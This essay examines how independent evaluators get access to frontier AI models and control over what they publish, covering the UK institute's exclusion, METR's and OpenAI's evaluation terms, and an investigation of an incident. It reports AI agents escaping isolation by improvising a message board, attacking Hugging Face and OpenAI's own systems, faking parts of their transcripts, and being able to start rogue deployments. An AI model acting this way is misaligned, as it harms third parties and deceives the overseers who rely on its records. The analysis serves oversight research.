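The exclusion is well established. Anthropic's launch announcement said that only a set of American organisations had the model, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in access in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) sets out Byrne's complaint to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply, which then proposed a date when members were away.

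Anthropic's reason for holding the model back is less certain. An unnamed source in the British government told the Financial Times that some officials suspected the United States had requested this, but the newspaper could not confirm it. Anthropic wrote only that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access at home and abroad. That statement is consistent with an American request, but also with Anthropic deciding on its own to be careful after June.

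On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the sources for each part of the story. An unnamed senior administration official explained the request to Politico, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The request is fairly well supported because sources in both governments described it, but no one had acknowledged it on the record. Politico inferred from what happened to Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic appeared to be complying.

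It is also unclear how many models the request affected. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described these as a possible second setback for the institute if the companies confirmed it, which neither had done.

Washington said it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a serious reason to delay access to models that can break into networks, because whoever sees such a model first learns which defences no longer work, but it does not justify permanent exclusion. The official also called the practice "our policy with every new frontier model". Only weeks earlier, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. This fits that policy if American agencies had already finished with the model. OpenAI did submit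 Astra for American review, but it is not public whether that review came before the institute's test.

A policy of "America first, then allies" can leave allies little time with a model before launch, even if nobody refuses them access. If a developer finishes a model 35 days before its planned launch and the US government uses the full 30 days that the June executive order allows for its review, the British institute has five days left.

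De Zoete replied that the institute still saw the models that mattered. Mint quoted him as saying that the institute's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", and he gave GPT-6 Astra as an example. This is a good answer if the institute's purpose is to warn the country. Leading developers tend to reach similar abilities within months of one another, so British companies can learn from a test of Astra roughly what attackers may soon be able to do. But such access isn't enough if the purpose is to find faults in a particular model, because a test of Astra can't show whether someone could get past the safeguards on Mythos 5.1.

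Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the British institute's exclusion a "worrying precedent" and argued that the institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Because the American centre no longer publishes its research, a US-only review could also leave the public with no government findings to read.

### The reversal and the months since

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times carried a Reuters account of that report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to Reuters. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, also relied on the Telegraph's report and called the reversal a big win for Britain.

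The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said on the record that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Headlines overstated what he had confirmed. Press accounts of the American request had named OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model doesn't show that either company had resumed access. Narayan also did not say whether the institute had received Argon before Google announced it on 30 September. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, which made it hard for them to announce that access had returned.

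Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It may have lasted longer, since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test 40 days before the reversal. They conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. Narayan came close to agreeing when he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

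Firmer evidence came on 1 December, when the institute published its Zero Energy results. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI had released the model publicly about two weeks before the results were published. So at least one of the two companies named in September had since given the institute an unreleased model and let it test without safeguards. The institute plans to test other companies' models but has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's, so the results do not show whether Anthropic has restored the access it gave before September.

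### A third party with a veto

The bargaining model in the previous section had two parties, the safety body and the developer. After the events of 2026, it also needs to include the government of the developer's home country. If a test can go ahead only when all three agree, and none of them gets anything without a deal, the Shapley value gives each a third of the gains. The body's share therefore falls from the half it would have had in a deal with the developer alone, even if its staff are just as skilled and the developer is just as friendly.

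The arithmetic probably understates the problem, because Washington cares mainly about its lead in AI and the security of its own networks, which it may value far more than anything a foreign institute can offer. Washington can also change the developer's incentives. Suppose a British test is worth 40 to a developer, but defying a White House request to refuse the test would lose it 60 through cancelled contracts or new restrictions. The developer is then better off without the test, however much it trusts the testers and even if the request is not legally binding.

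Anthropic had particular reason to expect such consequences. Earlier in the year the American government had designated it a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military uses of its models, and the June order had then taken two of its products off the market. RUSI argues that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse a voluntary request, and that developers without a shared standard for access face such pressure one at a time. A developer could point to a published standard when a government asked for an exception, though the standard wouldn't remove the pressure.

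Good relations with companies helped the institute obtain models from 2024 onwards, and de Zoete described "daily conversation" with Anthropic even in the month the institute went without Mythos 5.1. But those relations did not restore its access. Narayan credited conversations between governments, and no public account explains why the US government changed its position. The institute's access now depends partly on diplomacy that its own staff don't conduct, and the outcome may depend on matters unrelated to AI safety. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested in September that Britain might see American software earlier if it regulated online speech less.

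Observers disagreed about how lasting the change would be. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the exclusion "just the start" and thought Britain could not seriously plan on its institute having access for more than two years. He reasoned that the US government increasingly treats the country's AI lead as a security asset, so a foreign network that relies on early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal counts against the strongest form of his forecast but not against his reasoning, because the administration dropped its request but could still make another.

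Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded instead that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could penalise a company for refusing a test, but it could not cancel an American export order, and a company subject to both might stop selling the model in Britain.

### Countries without a frontier developer

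Most other bodies are in a weaker position than Britain's. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore have all formed institutes, but none received the first Mythos model for safety testing. Britain has no major developer of its own either, apart from Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London but has an American parent. Its institute stood out in April because it had built a reputation for useful testing over three years, but in September that reputation mattered less than being American.

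The European Union got access later and to an older model. After months of talks, its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026, about three months after Anthropic launched it. Mythos 5.1 was already out by then, but ENISA did not have it, Bloomberg reported. An agency can still learn a great deal about defending European networks from the older model, but it can't help fix faults before release, and its advice covers what attackers can do with the previous version rather than the current one.

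The EU's AI Office has a legal power to demand access to general-purpose models, which Britain's institute lacks. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the Office access voluntarily because it is a regulator and its findings could lead to enforcement. Britain's institute may therefore have gained some of its early access because it could not punish developers, which would help explain why the British government has been slow to change the law.

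Some governments are trying to reduce their exposure by building technology at home. In the June debate, the minister preferred to support industries, such as AI hardware, that would give Britain "leverage over key parts of the value chain", rather than rely only on a British rival to American models. She pointed to a £1.1 billion plan. In Emerson's terms, such support would make other countries more dependent on Britain, so they would also lose something if they cut it off. Several peers wanted the government to fund a British model instead. That might keep hospitals and ministries running if Washington closed access again, but the testers would still need the American models to find out what those models can do.

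## Control over what evaluators publish

After testing a model, an evaluator must be free to publish what it found. A developer can limit that freedom through a contract that lets it change or block the report. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also soften a finding without being asked.

Contracts vary in how much control they give developers over what evaluators publish. An approval right lets a developer hold back the whole report until it accepts the text. A redaction right lets it remove certain information, which may leave a conclusion in the report without some of its evidence. Under a confidentiality clause, the evaluator needs the developer's consent to publish what it learned in confidence. Reuters has seen an evaluation contract that contains such a clause. These clauses are normal in the technology industry, but their effect depends on what the contract counts as confidential.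 If the contract covers everything the evaluator sees inside the company, the evaluator needs consent for almost every new fact in its report, and the clause works much like an approval right.

OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. But even a team that designs every test itself may need permission to publish the results.

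Evaluators can limit what they publish even when no contract clause requires it, and the bargaining model above suggests that they do this most when the developer can easily replace them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Developers already had a say over evaluators' reports in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded in its comparison of AI developers that one company let evaluators publish independently after it had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. The company also wrote its own summary of their key findings. METR's public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Lucas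 Sato of METR listed these omissions in reply to a reader's question and wrote that none had affected the conclusions. Readers couldn't check that claim, but they learned what kind of material was missing.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR has described its own restraint in unusual detail. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and in May it published the results as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning text, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored them. METR assessed whole companies and plans to repeat the assessments periodically, so it did not have to cut testing short for an approaching launch.

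METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments. METR called these terms a meaningful improvement because earlier arrangements had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

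The companies still had considerable protection. Until a company approved the release of any non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public, a right known as silent exit. A company could therefore read METR's private report about it, then withdraw and keep the contents from the public.

Silent exit can make the companies that remain look safer than the industry as a whole. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have an embarrassing problem, that half of those 20 leave after reading their private reports, and that 4 of the other 80 leave for unrelated reasons. The public report would cover 86 companies, of which 10, or about 12 per cent, have a problem, compared with 20 per cent of the original 100. If exits were public, readers could work out that 10 of the 14 companies that left had a problem. Readers would also suspect the other 4, so even a company without a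 problem might want to leave silently.

Four companies finished the pilot, and readers can't tell whether another one started it and withdrew. But fewer companies might have joined if withdrawals had been made public. Developers could decline METR's invitation with little consequence, and a company unsure of what METR would find might have done so.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgment. The report states at the start that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions. But METR also wrote that some interesting details supporting its key claims had been removed without a notice to readers. METR therefore had more evidence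 for its argument than it could publish, and a sceptic might call a claim weak when the missing evidence had been redacted.

METR explained how its need for good relations with companies had affected the work. It had offered silent exit partly for that reason, and it had set a relatively high bar for resisting redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR nevertheless wrote, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations."

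Some of this restraint is ordinary editing, since any careful evaluator drops claims it can't defend. It would be a bias only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard, and METR did not say whether it did. The lack of comparisons between companies probably matters more, because a customer or legislator could not easily find out which of the four monitored its agents worst, so the worst company had less reason to improve.

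Despite its self-restraint, METR published its main finding, which was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), although they could not make these highly robust. This conclusion is uncomfortable for all four developers, but it is easier to publish than one that singles out a company METR will depend on for its next assessment.

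A reader commenting under METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's account supports the claim that the evaluator needs the relationship, but it doesn't show how much the companies needed METR. The companies did put staff time into an untested process, which suggests they got something from it.

METR has used other methods to show readers how a developer's involvement changes its work. When it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and a version updated to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix explaining the differences. This makes it harder to quietly soften a published criticism, though readers still can't see anything METR left out of the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also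 warned that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

In August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research made a similar admission about their investigation of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters, the investigators feared that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and this influenced how they drafted and redacted it. They were concerned about other evaluators' access as well as their own next contract. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) included the usual statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong version replied that nobody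 in another industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and later refuse the evaluators access.

### Promises of editorial freedom

By September 2026 the largest developers were promising evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". It wanted assessors and companies to agree on scope and access before testing, assessors to control their findings, and companies to protect sensitive information. The companies had not settled who would decide what was sensitive.

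Several other attempts to settle the terms were under way at the same time. Evaluators set out minimum conditions in a public letter. The White House accord of 29 September included independent evaluation but no details of how it should work. On 5 October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic itself acknowledged nobody had settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

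Anthropic and OpenAI privately asked for much more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, the companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while they learned how its models operate and the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose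 whether it had made major redactions.

Neither reply flatly contradicts the story. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, so the evidence for that claim is strong. OpenAI's denial covered the full text of a report, which leaves room for extensive control over parts of it. The claim that OpenAI sought strict control on 5 October depends on Reuters' anonymous sources, and the article does not say which side of the talks they came from.

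### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced an agreement that met several of these proposals. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

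Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. CNA reported that METR can publish them without prior approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can also question a redaction publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, METR can describe the nature of a removal and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

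The October terms are a considerable improvement on those for the Frontier Risk Report, which let companies redact any non-public information about themselves. They require Anthropic to fit each redaction into one of a few narrow categories, and they allow METR to tell readers if Anthropic applies those categories too broadly. If Anthropic removed a paragraph as legally privileged when it described a failed safety check, METR could not reveal the check, but it could say that it disputed the redaction and considered the missing material important. Journalists and legislators would then know what to ask Anthropic about.

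The exception for model architecture could still matter. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its donors, cites architecture information as one reason to believe that companies can usefully monitor models by reading their written reasoning. METR had concluded that none of the companies' most capable models could work through a long chain of steps without writing it out. If a developer later built a model that could, evaluators would want to warn the public, but the fact they needed to disclose might fall under the exception. Reuters reported more generally that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about risk.

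The agreement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In the middle tier, an evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may publicly challenge. In the top tier, an evaluator also gets employee-like access and has similar publication rights. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far.

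Anthropic has a reasonable case for starting new evaluators on a lower tier, since an organisation that has never handled the company's secrets could misjudge what is safe to publish. But the tiers also give evaluators a strong reason to please the company. SecureBio has been told that Anthropic will consider expanding its access and publication rights after the current review. An evaluator in that position knows that its report may affect whether it gets more access and publication rights, and it cannot publish the report without Anthropic's approval. METR got better terms because its long record of work for several developers made it harder to replace.

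METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. According to its *Updates*, METR has been publishing such reviews since October 2025, so these two are weak evidence of what the new agreement changed.

### OpenAI's pilot and its November agreements

OpenAI had already tried embedded evaluation, on stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring of AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

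OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Days before the summary appeared, OpenAI had told Reuters that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot's terms probably dated from before that statement, but OpenAI's "standard practice" still had at least one recent exception. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

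The risk of helping attackers was a good reason to shorten this report, but a much weaker reason to ban disclosure of the redactions. Saying that OpenAI had removed security details would help an attacker very little, and it would let readers know that the summary was incomplete.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside models). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length, and Apollo's are the most detailed. An Apollo team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo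 can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its findings. The restriction keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, but it gives the company a say over its own employees' testimony. Apollo's right to report a refusal makes the arrangement fairer, because OpenAI can't suppress a statement in secret.

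Transluce has a six-week assignment to examine OpenAI's evaluations of trained models. It can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A purchase would have fitted Pfeffer and Salancik's account of how companies manage dependence.

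METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second assessment, of monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the developer can remove or prevent | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
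|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report: METR with four developers | Any non-public information about itself; it could also leave silently before approving any for release | METR mentioned redactions it judged highly relevant |
| OpenAI summer pilot: METR and Redwood | Anything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within the summary | METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions |
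| Hugging Face investigation: METR and Redwood | Non-public information | A statement on whether redactions were important to the conclusions |
| Anthropic, lowest tier: SecureBio | The whole report, by withholding approval | No right announced |
| Anthropic, middle tier | Redacted material | The evaluator may publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, top tier: METR | Material in narrowly defined categories | METR may describe redactions and publicly challenge them |
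| OpenAI: Apollo | Confidential information, and staff statements that Apollo can't confirm without OpenAI | Apollo may explain how redactions and refused attestations limit its findings |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Results about internal-only models | No right announced |

Critics objected more to the limits on what OpenAI let the assessors see than to the redaction terms. Such limits affect publication too, because a developer rarely needs to redact what evaluators haven't found. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who isn't on the list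 therefore couldn't discuss a complaint about a manager's safety decision with Apollo without the company knowing about the conversation.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams, and that it set different terms for each assessor. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of the restrictions is based largely on announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

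OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. These are fair points about a first pilot, but they don't explain why the programme differs from the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI called the programme a retreat from that promise. They may hold a grievance, though they had also been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week at the company he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked why they had to negotiate at all after Altman's public commitment.

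The firings may have made OpenAI's remaining staff more careful about sharing information. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI said the reason was that information had been shared inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and that this could have a chilling effect whether or not the firings were justified. If so, evaluators would receive less information even if nobody edited their reports. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

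### Why developers want control

Trade secrets are the developers' main stated concern. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that took a company years to develop, and rivals could use even a short description of them. Reuters reported that companies also worry about staff carrying such information from one developer to another. Even an honest researcher could do this, because it is hard to forget a good solution seen at one company while examining the same problem at the next.

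One measure under discussion in October was to have company employees observe the embedded teams. An observer could stop someone from copying a file, but staff would speak less freely in front of one, and METR had asked for private interviews. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. If this applied only to individuals, an evaluation organisation could send different people to each company. A ban on whole organisations would make them give up their work with other developers, which would weaken their position in the next negotiation with the one they had chosen. METR made its November agreement with OpenAI a month after six METR staff had started at Anthropic, so neither company seems to have insisted on an organisation-wide ban.

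Security is a separate worry, because an outside organisation gives hackers another place to attack. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. It has tried to reassure developers by publishing its precautions in *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026). For example, staff can reach most of its services only from approved devices, and researchers can see records only from the models they have permission to study.

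These concerns justify some restrictions better than others. Company laptops and separate teams protect secrets during an evaluation, and narrow redactions protect them when the evaluator publishes. An approval right over the full report goes further, since the developer could use it to block a conclusion that contains no secrets. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that at least one developer considered the narrower protections sufficient for an evaluator it knew well.

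Developers also have a financial reason to want control. Reuters noted that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market flotations, and an alarming report could lower those valuations. No company gave this as a reason for wanting to approve reports. The right to dispute redactions publicly is valuable partly because the evaluator has seen the redacted text and can judge whether the redaction protects a method or the share price.

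### Public pressure and the change of terms

Anthropic reached its agreement with METR ten days after reportedly demanding strict editorial control. Reuters' story about the talks appeared during the week of the agreement, but the publicity may not explain the change, because one source said Anthropic's position had already moved by 8 October, before the story came out. The company may have known by then that reporters were asking questions, or it may have moved for other reasons. Amodei had made his promise in public a month earlier, evaluators had published their conditions, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the industry. Negotiators also often start by asking for more than they expect to get, so Anthropic might have ended up with similar terms even if the talks had stayed private.

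Anthropic stopped insisting on approval over METR's reports between 5 and 15 October. That was too little time to invent a new way of protecting its secrets, so approval was probably never essential to protecting them. The company may have merely preferred to have it, and given it up once insisting on it began to harm the company's interests, or once METR accepted limits on what its staff could see.

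A public promise can strengthen an evaluator's bargaining position even if nobody can enforce it. In the earlier example, a developer that could get 60 without a deal left the evaluator with 20 out of 100. If the loss of trust from breaking a promise of editorial freedom would reduce that 60 to 40, the evaluator's share would rise to 30. The promise helps a particular evaluator much less if the developer can keep it by signing with a more compliant one, because most of the public will notice only that the developer now has embedded evaluators.

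OpenAI's terms suggest that pressure alone doesn't determine what a developer agrees to. OpenAI had made much the same promise as Anthropic and faced more public anger after its agents attacked Hugging Face. California sued it the same week as its November announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but the sentence it quotes says only that the assessments support the company's commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI still gave its four assessors narrower access than Anthropic had given METR, and it could say it was meeting the accord because the accord didn't define an independent evaluation. Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, and either could ask for stricter terms in its next agreement, when fewer people may be paying attention.

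## Evaluation data and internal records

An evaluator that controls its own report still depends on the developer for much of the evidence in it. Testing a model shows how it behaves in the test, but not which training rewards encouraged that behaviour, what the company's own agents did last month, or what staff noticed at the time. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that because developers hold the data, the logs and the model, they largely control what evaluators assess and how others interpret the results. As an evaluator, Chowdhury has an interest in wider access, but few people in the field would dispute the point.

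Training records cover the data a model learned from and the tasks and rewards that shaped it afterwards. They can help evaluators work out why a model misbehaves and whether a planned fix deals with the cause. Transcripts record what an agent did, step by step, often with its written reasoning. Server logs record some of the same actions independently of the agent, and incident files record who noticed a problem and when. Evaluators also need staff to tell them which of these records exist and which are unreliable, because they can't request a dataset they don't know about.

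### What a selection hides

Suppose a company holds 1,000 transcripts, and 50 of them show serious misconduct. An evaluator that reads 100 chosen at random has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing none of the 50. If the company chooses the 100, it can leave out all of the misconduct, and the evaluator won't be able to tell from those transcripts that the misconduct occurred.

Even an honest company can give an evaluator an incomplete set of transcripts. Staff choose what to search for when they look for transcripts of an incident, so they will miss any misconduct they haven't thought of. The evaluator can't find the gap by reading the selected transcripts more carefully. It needs to compare them with a record that didn't come from the same search, such as a list of every agent the company started that week.

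### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research had such a record when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another improvised a message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood spend two days on its premises to answer seven questions.

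The researchers started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The researchers wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know how complete the data was.

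On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for much broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if the report clearly described what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer, explaining that the full data would take substantial extra time to assemble, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

To measure the gap, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board during that visit and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages. It concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It collected a fuller set of transcripts and invited the researchers back again for 15 and 16 August.

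The new set held almost 1,200 transcripts and included any agent whose transcript mentioned the board. With the earlier transcripts, the researchers had about 1,300. This time they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. Many transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so Wijk and colleagues estimated overall coverage at a bit over 90 per cent.

The extra data changed the findings. It let the researchers work out who had written and read which messages, and so how the largest joint projects had developed. Together with a new search, it also helped them discover that agents had faked small parts of their own transcripts, in about 7 per cent of cases. If they had written the report after the planned two days, they would have described a large, organised effort using only a minority of its records.

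It is unclear how much of the improvement came from bargaining. OpenAI had a reason to supply the rest of the data, since a report stating that its authors had seen less than a third of the activity would have been less useful to the company. But OpenAI was still carrying out its own investigation and may not have had the data ready in July. It also confirmed an unflattering estimate with a larger sample, which a company trying to hide the gap would have been unlikely to do.

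OpenAI also restricted the investigation in ways that more transcripts could not fix. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and how the behaviour arose. METR had proposed a wider inquiry in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and accepted that a full investigation might take weeks or months. The outside researchers at OpenAI had six days. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves.

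Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no sign of deliberate deception but were not confident they would have detected it.

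OpenAI's feedback led to changes in the structure, emphasis and tone of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The investigators worried about deterring future invitations, but they stood by their substantive claims. They also praised OpenAI for being "very forthcoming" and called the exercise an excellent precedent. People who hope for another invitation have a reason to be generous, but the report's timeline gives the praise some support, with dates and numbers for what OpenAI supplied. Some readers were less impressed, including a commenter on the LessWrong version who wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes and can compel evidence.

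### Staff as a source

Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth, partly to explain how the company had built the datasets. The main technical contact was Tomek Korbak. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October.

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said they had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

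Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. In Wang's case, OpenAI instead cited her access to an executive's email.

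The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* connects the dismissals to a leak inquiry. On 1 September, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the Hugging Face investigation. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

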